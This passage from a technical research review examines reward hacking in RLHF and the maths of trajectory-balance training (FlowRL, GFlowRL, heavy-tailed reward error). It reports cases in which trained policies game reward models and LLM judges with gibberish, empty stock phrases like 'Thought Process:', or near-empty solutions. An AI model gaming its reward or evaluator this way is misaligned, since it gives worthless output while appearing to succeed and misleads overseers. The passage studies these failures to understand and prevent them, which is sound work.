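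The policy could instead approach gibberish gradually, if each step scored better than the last. Zhang and colleagues found that random tokens and unoptimised nonsense both scored well below good answers, so a policy that began to mix arbitrary nonsense into good answers would probably lose reward at first. There may be routes that avoid this drop, such as sentences that gradually fill up with words the reward model overrates, but they did not look for them.

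Bukharin and colleagues' baseline is a more direct test because it used ordinary training. In their synthetic experiment, only 1.3% of the baseline's responses to test prompts had an above-average proxy score but a gold reward about two standard deviations below average. Most of the responses were good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, used on-policy reinforcement learning with a length penalty against the same Qwen reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The developers released the resulting model, so it probably did not write gibberish. However, the published training curves track reward-model scores and response length, neither of which would reliably reveal worthless text.

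Other ordinary runs have ended in degenerate text. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.005), and the reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The proxy reward kept rising while quality collapsed. By the end, a language-model judge preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's in only 0.37% of cases on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, compared with the 50% expected if training had changed nothing.

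One prompt asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace and defence. The policy responded with phrases such as "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Fu and colleagues describe this pattern as incoherent text stuffed with words that seem to earn reward. They do not give this response's score, but the reward model probably scored such text highly, since the average score was rising. Another response, from a run on different data, was readable but praised Caribbean holidays at length without making the price comparison the user had asked for.

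The training setup affected the outcome. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the policy won more comparisons. They also ran PPO on a second dataset with four base models, one of which, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse. With Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, quality first declined while the proxy reward rose, and then both fell sharply. In that last phase the reward model correctly gave the output low scores, so degenerate output alone does not show that a reward model overrates it. Fu and colleagues attribute such breakdowns to PPO's critic, which predicts future reward and can be destabilised by large rewards.

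Their PPO implementation also drew its batches from a replay buffer, which held only four batches and was sampled without regard to score. The case is therefore slightly off-policy, but it does not test long storage or sampling by reward.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an even more complete collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions using REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The reward came from a judge, a larger language model that was given the question, the response and a reference answer, and output yes or no. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the policy's responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses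 as correct.

The case is only partly comparable because this judge is not a reward model trained on comparisons. But it shows how easily training can find a worthless response when that response is short and familiar. A model that reasons before answering often begins with such a phrase, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it. The run sampled about 120,000 responses, so it had many chances to discover this.

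*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a milder case. The reward came from a model's answers to questions about each response, such as whether it was correct. When training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the written reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task.

These cases don't show how common the problem is, since researchers are more likely to write up a dramatic collapse than an uneventful run. Wang and colleagues state in their survey that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse, and that models more often learn to look good under evaluation. In all these documented failures, the worthless text is close to what the starting model could already write, such as an opening phrase, stock reasoning or real words in grammatical but empty sentences. None of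 it resembles the multilingual token strings that Zhang and colleagues found.

A search for high-scoring token strings may be a poor guide to what training will find. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried both search and training on the same process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem from 0 to 1. Adding 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions raised the average score given by one small model, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, where it lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.44.

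The Qwen model looks robust by that test, but a policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against it learned to avoid errors by writing almost nothing. Across their training experiments, policies reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The policy probably learned to write so little because they used the Qwen model's lowest score for any step as the score for the whole solution. They suggest that the token search failed under this rule because tokens that raised one step's score lowered another's. The rule also favours responses with hardly any steps, since they contain little that could receive a low score.

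## How trajectory balance learns from scored responses

The effect of a worthless, high-scoring response in a training batch on the policy depends on the training objective. Trajectory balance is an objective from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects such as molecules one piece at a time. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a faster way to train these networks.

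A GFlowNet is trained to generate each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If there are only three possible molecules, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A policy that maximises reward produces only the molecule with a reward of 6. Sampling in proportion to reward is useful when researchers want many different candidates.

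The rewards in this research were often learned scores too. In one experiment, Whitammer and colleagues generated short proteins, called peptides, that might kill microbes. The reward came from a classifier trained on 6,438 known antimicrobial peptides and 9,522 other sequences. The top 100 peptides from trajectory balance had an average reward of 0.85, against 0.80 for the best standard reinforcement-learning method, and were about twice as varied. But the same classifier supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, so the experiment could not have detected over-optimisation.

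Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighbouring steps in the construction of an object. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that such losses need many updates to carry information about the final reward back to the early steps. Trajectory balance compares the probability of the whole trajectory with the reward, so a single update adjusts every step, but its gradients can vary a lot between samples, especially for long trajectories.

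A molecule can usually be assembled in several different orders, and the original loss has an extra term to account for this. A language model writes from left to right, so it can produce a given sequence of tokens in only one way, and the extra term disappears. Whitammer and colleagues note that GFlowNet training is then equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for randomness, so for language models trajectory balance is a new way to reach the same optimum.

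### The loss for language models

To apply trajectory balance to a language model, researchers define the GFlowNet reward of a response as π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward model's score. The target distribution is proportional to this reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and score 3 and 1, then with β = 0.2 the target makes the higher-scoring response about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Sampling in proportion to the score would make it only three times as likely.

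The loss for one response is

L(y) = [log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β]².

The terms are as follows:

- log π(y|x) is the response's log-probability under the current policy.
- log π_ref(y|x) is its log-probability under the reference policy, and stays fixed.
- r(x, y)/β converts the score into nats. With β = 0.2, one point is worth 5 nats.
- log Z(x) is the log of the normaliser, which the trainer has to learn or estimate.

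The expression inside the square brackets is the residual. It is positive if the model gives the response a higher probability than the target distribution does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Squaring the residual penalises both errors.

If the residual is zero for every response to a prompt, rearranging gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so Z(x) is the true normaliser and the policy is the target distribution that solves the KL-penalised objective. That target includes any errors in the scores, so a lower loss does not imply better text.

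### Why the source of the responses does not change the solution

Suppose the trainer draws responses from a distribution q, which could be the current policy, an older policy or a mixture. The average loss is then the mean squared residual under q. Squared residuals are never negative, so if q gives every response some chance of being drawn, the average can be zero only if every residual is zero. Changing q changes the weight on each residual, but not the policy that makes them all zero. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) relies on a more general form of this result, which covers objects that can be built in several ways. The minimum is still unique for these objects if the extra term that accounts for the different ways is fixed.

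The guarantee has two conditions that practical training does not meet. One is that the policy can represent the target exactly. If a network cannot bring every residual to zero, q affects which errors training reduces most.

The other condition is full support, meaning that every response has some chance of being drawn. A replay buffer holds a tiny fraction of possible text. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all three score zero. The target is then the reference policy itself, with Z = 1. If the buffer contains only A and B, a policy with probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60 also has zero loss, with Z = 2. The loss fixes the odds between A and B, but it doesn't prevent C from tripling in probability. The probability of text outside the buffer depends on how the network generalises from the text inside it.

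The sampling distribution also matters for the path that training takes. The gradient of the loss for one response is

2 · residual · ∇log π(y|x).

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative residual raises the response's probability and a positive one lowers it. If the responses come from the current policy, the average of this gradient is twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_target). *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for language models, and *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier proof to include the gradient for the normaliser.

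The standard KL-penalised objective is −β times the same divergence, plus a constant. So on fresh samples, trajectory balance pushes the policy in the same average direction as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It has no built-in tendency to avoid or favour meaningless text. The two methods can still differ because of stored responses, gradient noise and changes that developers make to the loss.

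The proof also shows that an error in log Z can bias the gradient when responses come from a buffer. An error of c adds c to every residual, which adds 2c · ∇log π(y|x) to the gradient. This term averages to zero over responses from the current policy, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. It generally does not average to zero over responses from a buffer, so an overestimate of log Z lowers the probabilities of the stored responses as a group, and an underestimate raises them.

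### Estimating the normaliser from a batch

Whitammer and colleagues learned log Z as a single number alongside the policy, with a higher learning rate than the policy's. A language model needs a different log Z for each prompt. One option is to train a second network to predict it, and another is to avoid learning it by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

Richter, Boustati and colleagues developed the second approach in *VarGrad* (2020) for a different problem, approximating probability distributions that are too complex to compute exactly. Their loss is half the variance of log(q/p), where q is the approximation and p is the target distribution. An unknown normaliser adds the same constant to every log-ratio, so it doesn't affect the variance. If the variance is zero, q/p is the same everywhere, and because both distributions sum to one, that ratio must be 1. This again holds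 for any sampling distribution with enough support.

For K responses to one prompt, the equivalent estimate is

log Ẑ(x) = average over the K responses of [r(x, y)/β − log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Putting this value into the trajectory-balance loss makes the K residuals sum to zero, so each response is effectively compared with the others in its batch. Richter and colleagues showed that the resulting gradient matches that of an existing method that uses the average of the other samples as a baseline.

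The estimate is usually too low. If the responses come from the current policy, the estimate's expected value is log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_target), which equals log Z(x) only when the policy matches the target. On fresh samples this error does no harm on average, for the reason given above. The estimate is also noisy when K is small. Bartoldson and colleagues use this version of the loss in their asynchronous system. To reduce the noise, they trained on 20 responses per prompt, while comparable methods used about four.

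### One update by hand

Suppose a batch contains four responses to one prompt. Two are good answers that score 1, one is a poor answer that scores 0, and one is gibberish that scores 3. Let β = 0.2, and let the policy still equal the reference policy. Then log(π/π_ref) is zero for every response, and the batch estimate is just the average of the scores divided by β:

log Ẑ = (5 + 5 + 0 + 15) / 4 = 6.25.

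Each residual is 6.25 minus the response's own score divided by β. To see the effect on probabilities, suppose also that these are the only four possible responses, each starts at 25%, and the policy has a separate adjustable log-weight for each. The table shows one gradient step, sized to change each log-weight by a tenth of its residual.

| Response | Score | Score/β | Residual | Probability after one step | Target probability |
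|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 19% | 0.005% |
| Good answer | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 19% | 0.005% |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 11% | 0.00003% |
| Gibberish | 3 | 15 | −8.75 | 51% | 99.99% |

The gibberish has the only negative residual, which is also the largest in absolute value. Its probability doubles, while both good answers become less likely. If the trainer repeats the step on the same four responses, every residual shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 20 steps the gibberish has a probability of 99.97%. A real network changes far less in one step, and its responses share parameters, so an update to one also changes the probabilities of others.

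Without the gibberish, the good answers would have become more likely. The batch estimate for the other three responses is 3.33, so each good answer has a residual of −1.67 and the poor answer has a residual of 3.33. The one misjudged response therefore reverses the update for the good answers. In this batch of four, that happens whenever the gibberish scores above 2, because the batch average then exceeds 1.

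In this first update, β affects how strongly the loss pushes each response, but not which responses become more likely. The larger the batch, the less one wrong score affects the good answers. With 19 answers that score 1 and one piece of gibberish that scores 3, the estimate is 5.5, so the good answers have residuals of only 0.5. The gibberish has a residual of −9.5, slightly larger in magnitude than before, so the larger batch does not weaken the push on it.

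The true log Z in the four-response example is 13.6, more than twice the batch estimate. Using the true value would change the residuals to 8.6, 8.6, 13.6 and −1.4, and the gibberish would then seem to have the smallest error. But a more accurate normaliser does not correct a bad score, and the probabilities after the step would be the same as with the batch estimate, because the four responses start out equally likely and make up the whole distribution.

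The gibberish's reference probability does not affect its residual in this first update. The policy's probabilities enter the loss only as log(π/π_ref), the change from the reference policy, which starts at zero for every response. The reference probability does affect how often the policy produces the gibberish and what probability the gibberish has once its residual reaches zero.

### FlowRL: a learned normaliser for long responses

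Researchers began using trajectory balance to train reasoning models in 2025 and 2026. Zhu and colleagues designed FlowRL for mathematics and programming problems, where a response can be up to 8,000 tokens long. They wanted the policy to keep several ways of solving a problem, since reward-maximising methods often settle on one.

They train a small three-layer network to predict log Z(x) from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. They also divide the log-probabilities of each response by its length, because gradients otherwise explode on long responses. If the policy's log-probability differs from the reference policy's by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the difference over 8,000 tokens is 80 nats, compared with a gap of 15 nats between the gibberish and the poor answer in the four-response example. Dividing by length makes training more stable but changes the target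 distribution.

FlowRL's third addition is to multiply each squared residual by an importance weight, the usual correction for responses generated by an older policy. The trainer clips the weight to a range around 1. Without these weights, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.63% to 26.71%.

That is a large drop for a loss whose minimum does not depend on where the responses come from. Zhu and colleagues justify the weights by saying trajectory balance assumes fresh samples from the current policy. Strictly, its equivalence to the KL objective requires fresh samples, but its minimum is the same without them. The drop suggests that a network trained for a limited number of steps can end up far from that minimum, so the choice of samples matters a great deal in practice.

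FlowRL also rescales the rewards for each prompt to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With eight responses per prompt, no response can be more than 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, however extreme its original score. This limits the size of an outlier, but the outlier still has the highest reward in the batch. FlowRL then divides the rescaled rewards by β, which is about 0.07 in its main experiments, so even a moderate lead in reward becomes large.

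With the full FlowRL method, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.4%, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. A language-model judge also rated FlowRL's solutions as more diverse.

### GFlowRL: a batch estimate and clipped residuals

In *GFlowRL*, a Microsoft Research paper that shares two authors with FlowRL, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the learned normaliser isn't worth the trouble it causes. They point out that the language model starts training with a great deal of knowledge and needs only a few hundred updates, while the normaliser network starts from random values and has to learn a difficult function in the same short time.

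To test whether the learned normaliser contributes anything, the researchers replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 36.19% with noise and 35.61% with the learned normaliser. With noise, the model scored about eight points higher on the AMC 2023 benchmark and about five points lower on Minerva. Because the benchmark results varied this much, the half-point difference in the average is weak evidence that noise is better, but it does suggest that the learned values contributed little.

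The gradient formula offers an explanation, which is that a random number unrelated to the response adds noise to each update but, on fresh samples, changes the average update little or not at all. FlowRL's samples are fairly fresh, so the result may not carry over to training from a large replay buffer, where errors in log Z don't cancel. It also did not fully carry over to a larger model with 32 billion parameters, where accuracy was 44.73% with noise and 48.39% with the learned normaliser.

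The evidence that the learned normaliser destabilises training is stronger. In a 421-step FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found that the size of the gradient exceeded one million on 55 steps. It never exceeded seven for GRPO or GFlowRL. FlowRL still reached good accuracy on mathematics, perhaps because trainers commonly scale down oversized gradients before applying them. However, it failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It also failed on a red-teaming task, in which a model learns to write prompts that make other models misbehave.

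GFlowRL replaces the normaliser network with a batch estimate like the one described above, calculated from the responses already generated for the prompt. It keeps length normalisation and importance weights. Liu and colleagues prove that, without length normalisation, a policy must equal the usual target distribution if its loss is zero and the estimate is consistent with it. They do not claim that training always reaches that distribution.

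They also report that an earlier variance loss similar to VarGrad barely improved on the untrained model in their experiments. On a fresh batch, that loss and the batch estimate would give the same gradient if nothing else differed, so much of GFlowRL's improvement probably comes from its other components.

GFlowRL clips every residual to a range from −ε_low to +ε_high before each update, with ε_low smaller than ε_high. A negative residual raises a response's probability, so the formula limits increases more tightly than decreases. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite effect, saying that clipping gives the policy more room to raise the probability of correct solutions.

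The published settings list clipping values of 0.2 and 0.28. If these are the limits on the residuals, those in the four-response example become 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 and −0.20. Clipping then makes the push on the gibberish about 44 times weaker, but the gibberish still becomes more likely and the good answers less likely. Swapping the two limits would not change these directions. Clipping also gives the good answers and the poor one the same residual, which removes the distinction between them.

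In the experiments, removing clipping lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 40.92% to 37.02% and made the average gradient about six times as large. At 32 billion parameters, the full method scored 50.4%, compared with 48.4% for FlowRL. Training was also stable on a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters.

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. A mathematics response is rewarded if its final answer is correct, and a program is rewarded if it passes tests. Gibberish generally fails such checks, so it would score 0 in the four-response example and its probability would fall. The red-teaming task has a noisier reward, but Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacks succeeded and did not measure whether a flawed score had led the policy towards worthless text. Bartoldson and colleagues' summarisation experiments are more relevant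 because they used a reward model trained on human preferences. They also lowered β from 1 to 0.05 during training, which increased the weight of a one-point error in the score from 1 nat to 20.

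## When the reference policy holds meaningless responses down

In the four-response update, the gibberish's reference probability made no difference to the first step of training. It does affect where training ends, because the target distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β). A response that the reference policy almost never generates therefore needs a very high reward to become common, and the reward needed depends on β and the response's reference probability.

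### The overtaking condition

Let G be a meaningless response and A a good answer to the same prompt. Taking logarithms of the ratio between their target probabilities shows that G is more probable than A under the target exactly when

(r(G) − r(A))/β > log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(G).

The left side is G's score advantage, converted to nats. The right side is how much higher the good answer's log-probability is than G's under the reference policy.

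Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy writes a good answer with probability 0.6, a bland one with probability 0.3999 and gibberish with probability 0.0001. The reward model gives them rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The table shows the target distribution for several values of β. Average quality is the mean reward with the gibberish counted as 0 instead of 3.

| β | Good answer | Bland answer | Gibberish | Average score | Average quality |
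|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 87% | 2% | 11% | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.1% | 79% | 2.57 | 0.21 |

The reference policy favours the good answer by log(0.6/0.0001), or 8.7 nats, while the gibberish scores 2 points more. The gibberish therefore becomes more likely than the good answer when β falls below 2/8.7, or 0.23. As β falls, average quality rises and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising. This is the usual over-optimisation curve, and here it comes from the target alone, without any training error. The change is also abrupt. A developer who halved β from 1 to 0.5 would see better answers, with gibberish in fewer than one response in 100, and would have little warning that gibberish is more likely than the good answer at 0.2.

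If the reference policy wrote the gibberish ten times less often, the head start would grow by only log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the crossover would move only from 0.23 to 0.18. But the score gap has no built-in limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training is based on which response people prefer but not on how strongly they prefer it, so a reward model's error can grow without bound even when its training loss is as low as possible.

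Real prompts have a huge number of acceptable answers, each very improbable. The condition still applies if A and G stand for groups of responses with equal scores, and each group's total reference probability replaces that of a single response. It then depends on how often the reference policy writes any high-scoring gibberish compared with how often it writes any good answer.

### Long, repetitive and short text

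The reference policy gives long random-looking text a very low probability. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings, and their best one had at most 133 tokens and a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the Llama chat model, or roughly −10 nats per token. Tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 have a log-probability of −10.4 nats each, so the string was about as likely under the chat model as under random sampling.

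At 10 nats per token, a string of 2,048 tokens has a log-probability of about −20,500 nats under the reference policy, while the combined log-probability of all good answers is almost zero. The strongest gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found was of this length and scored an average of 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers. Such a string would become more probable than the good answers once β fell to about 0.0013, which is 26.3 divided by 20,500. Counting variants of the string hardly changes this threshold. If every position had two interchangeable tokens, the combined log-probability of all 2^2048 variants would be only 1,420 nats higher than that of a single string.

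This estimate assumes that every token is improbable under the reference policy, but the published attacks are highly repetitive. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model usually gives it a high probability of occurring again. As an example with invented figures, suppose the first 50 tokens have a negative log-probability of 10 nats each and the remaining 1,998 have a probability of 0.9 each, or about 0.1 nats. The whole string then totals about 700 nats, and it overtakes when β falls below 0.038. Length alone therefore offers little protection once the text repeats itself. Fu and colleagues' PPO run, which ended in strings of empty phrases, used a β of 0.005, though the two values are only roughly comparable because different reward models score on different scales.

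The protection is weakest against short, familiar text. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to write "Thought Process:" and stop. Suppose the starting model did this once in a million responses, which is a disadvantage of 13.8 nats. If a "yes" from the judge scores one point more than a "no", the reward gives the empty phrase an advantage of 100 nats (1/0.01) over any answer that the judge rejects. The starting model would outweigh that advantage only if it wrote the phrase less than once in 10^43 responses.

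On questions where the judge accepts the policy's real answers, those answers score as high as the empty phrase, so the target keeps the phrase rare. But the trained policy wrote it on 94% of questions. Training on questions the policy could not answer probably made the phrase more likely on the rest too, since one network handles every prompt. If so, a target that keeps the phrase rare on most prompts does not guarantee that the trained policy will do the same.

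### What dividing by length does

FlowRL and GFlowRL, the two systems that apply trajectory balance to long reasoning, divide each response's log-ratio by its length L. This changes the target distribution. Setting the residual to zero gives

(1/L) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and multiplying by L and exponentiating gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(L · r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)^L.

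If all responses to a prompt have the same length, Z(x)^L is a constant, and the target is the reference policy times exp(L · reward/β), which is the ordinary target with β divided by L. In the three-response example, ordinary trajectory balance with β = 1 gives the gibberish a probability of 0.1%. With length normalisation and five-token responses, the same β gives it 79%, as if β were 0.2. FlowRL's β is about 0.07 and its responses are up to 8,000 tokens long, so at that length the effective β is about 0.000008.

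The score advantage now only has to exceed β times the head start per token. Good answers have a head start of about 10 nats per token over random-looking text of any length, so an advantage of 10β is enough, or about 0.7 at FlowRL's setting. Without dividing by length, a 2,048-token string would need an advantage of more than 1,300. FlowRL measures rewards in standard deviations within each group of responses, and a score 0.7 standard deviations above the good answers is not unusual.

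Z(x)^L varies when responses differ in length. If a response's r/β exceeds log Z(x), its reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its length, so of two responses with the same high score, the longer one gains more. This helps a meaningless string that has to be long to score well, as in Zhang, Huo and colleagues' truncation test.

Zhu and colleagues present the division as a form of reward shaping that balances long and short responses and steadies training, and they do not discuss its effect on the target. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix, including the L-fold change for responses of equal length, but their main text calls the division "a mild approximation" whose effect vanishes when lengths are nearly uniform. In that case, the distortion between long and short responses vanishes, but the reference policy's restraint is still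 much weaker than it was without the division.

Training may stop well short of this target. For a given residual, dividing by L also makes the gradient L times smaller, and these runs last only a few hundred updates. When Liu and colleagues varied β from 1 to 0.1, average accuracy on mathematics stayed between 37.2% and 38.2%, so the strength of the restraint made little difference there. Gibberish gets no reward on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The weaker restraint could matter a great deal with a learned reward model, but neither group tested that case.

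### Light and heavy tails

The overtaking condition compares two responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends the comparison to the whole range of scores, examining whether the reference policy holds meaningless responses down strongly enough to offset their scores as those scores rise.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the rarity of a score above t, measured as −log P(score > t), grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t. A high enough score divided by β therefore exceeds its rarity, however large β is. Distributions without this property, such as the exponential and the normal, are light-tailed.

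Their first theorem assumes only that the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. It concludes that some other distribution of scores has an average as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. This adds about c to the average, because each of those scores is at least t. It costs at most about

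(c/t) · (−log P(score > t))

in KL. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises. With an exponential tail the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the cost never falls to zero.

A further theorem extends this to language models. Appending a token has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over responses, some policy produces it. Another result shows that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average quality. Together these results imply that when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the model they started from. None of this requires error and quality to be independent. However, the theorems only prove that such policies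 exist. Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

The reassuring theorem, that light-tailed errors let quality rise without limit as β approaches zero, does need independence. The form of the target explains why, since

exp(reward/β) = exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β).

If error is independent of quality, the last factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels when the target is rescaled to sum to one. The optimal policy has exactly the quality it would have had with a perfect reward model, and the error only adds to its KL. (For this to hold at every β, the error's tail must be lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is.)

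Light tails keep the averages finite, but the good outcome comes from scoring errors being independent of response quality. Meaningless text with a high score breaks that assumption. In the three-response example, the scores are bounded and so have no heavy tail, but the target still fails at β = 0.2 because the only overrated response is the worthless one.

Kwa and colleagues give a subtler counterexample. Quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Yet if one keeps only responses with a reward above a threshold and raises the threshold, their average quality does not grow without limit. Very high rewards are easiest to reach through a large error, and only middling responses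 have errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero. It is in fact 1, because responses at the top of the middling range need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold.)

Their last two theorems cover that kind of selection, which resembles best-of-n, and assume that error and quality are independent. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail and quality has a clearly lighter one, average quality falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, but also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

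### What the measurements cover

A reward model with a limited context can score only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well.

They also scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two reward models. The scores from the smaller model, built on Pythia 1.4B, looked roughly normal. Those from Starling 7B-alpha were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They give more weight to the samples from the Llama chat model, which looked light-tailed, because a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than one that outputs random tokens.

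A sample of 16,000 responses will probably miss any kind of response much rarer than about one in 16,000, or 9.7 nats. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of two points adds 40 nats to a response's log-weight in the target distribution, so a kind of response far too rare to appear in the sample could still dominate the target.

The direct search, which was meant to find higher scores, produced a best string scoring 2.24 after 1,000 iterations, compared with an average of about −0.33 for the chat model's responses. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points of average reward. With the same KL, a policy could instead write only responses that score in the top one in 600,000 of its ordinary responses, and gain far more. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher scores.

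The 2026 attacks on newer reward models found much higher scores. Whether they overturn the earlier conclusion depends on how many points a string gains per nat of improbability, which is also the β at which it overtakes ordinary responses. Kwa and colleagues' string gained 2.57 points for 1,340 nats, or 0.0019 points per nat. The 2,048-token gibberish would gain only 0.0013 points per nat if each token added 10 nats. If repetition reduced the total to 700 nats, it would gain 0.038 points per nat, about 20 times as much as the earlier string. These comparisons are rough because the reward models differ in scale. Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not report their strings' probabilities under an ordinary policy. Anyone with the strings and a reference model could calculate them in minutes, which would show how much the reference policy protects against this kind of text.

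The most direct reply to *Catastrophic Goodhart* comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their proposal is to replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α, which for α above 1 is

log E[(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^α] / (α − 1), averaged over responses from the reference policy.

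This divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1, and larger values of α penalise big increases in a response's probability more heavily. Under a fixed limit on the divergence, the best policy drops every response that scores below some threshold. It weights the rest by a power of their distance above the threshold, rather than by an exponential of the score as it would under KL. At α = 2 the weight is proportional to that distance, which links the method to chi-squared penalties. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting the divergence caps the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, whereas limiting KL does not.

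To test this, they created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for up to 1,500 steps with β = 1 and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. These results support the theory about heavy tails but don't show whether real reward models have them.

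A second experiment seems more relevant to this question. Zhang, Li and colleagues reran the gibberish attack on the same Llama reward model, with penalties added and responses limited to 512 tokens. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties, the tail was lighter, and both models' scores rose together before levelling off.

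However, the attack re-encodes the policy's tokens before they reach the reward model, while the penalty compares the policy with its own starting model on the text as the policy wrote it. That text can be fluent and probable even when the re-encoded version is nonsense. In ordinary training, the policy would be penalised for every improbable token of the gibberish. The re-encoding also scrambles the text under either penalty, so a rising score from the second reward model is poor evidence that the text improved. The theorems concern the tail under the reference policy, but the heavier tail appeared in responses from the trained attacker.

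*Best-of-Tails* (2026), a study of selecting among sampled responses, focuses on the reference policy's tail, which it estimates separately for each prompt. It rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. A prompt where one extremely rare string of gibberish has the top score would therefore count as light-tailed, so the label is little help in judging whether such a string could overtake good answers at a small β.

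## Whether sampling by reward amplifies meaningless responses

The target distribution determines how common a meaningless response would become if training ran to completion. Real runs stop well before that, so the outcome also depends on how often the trainer samples each response. If the trainer samples high-scoring responses more often, meaningless responses that score highly could become more common than they would after the same number of updates on evenly sampled responses.

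### How TBA fills and samples its buffer

Bartoldson and colleagues' asynchronous system, Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), generates text on machines called searchers. Each searcher holds a slightly outdated copy of the policy and stores its scored responses locally. Every k training steps, the system pauses briefly to merge these local stores into the shared buffer and give the searchers the current policy.

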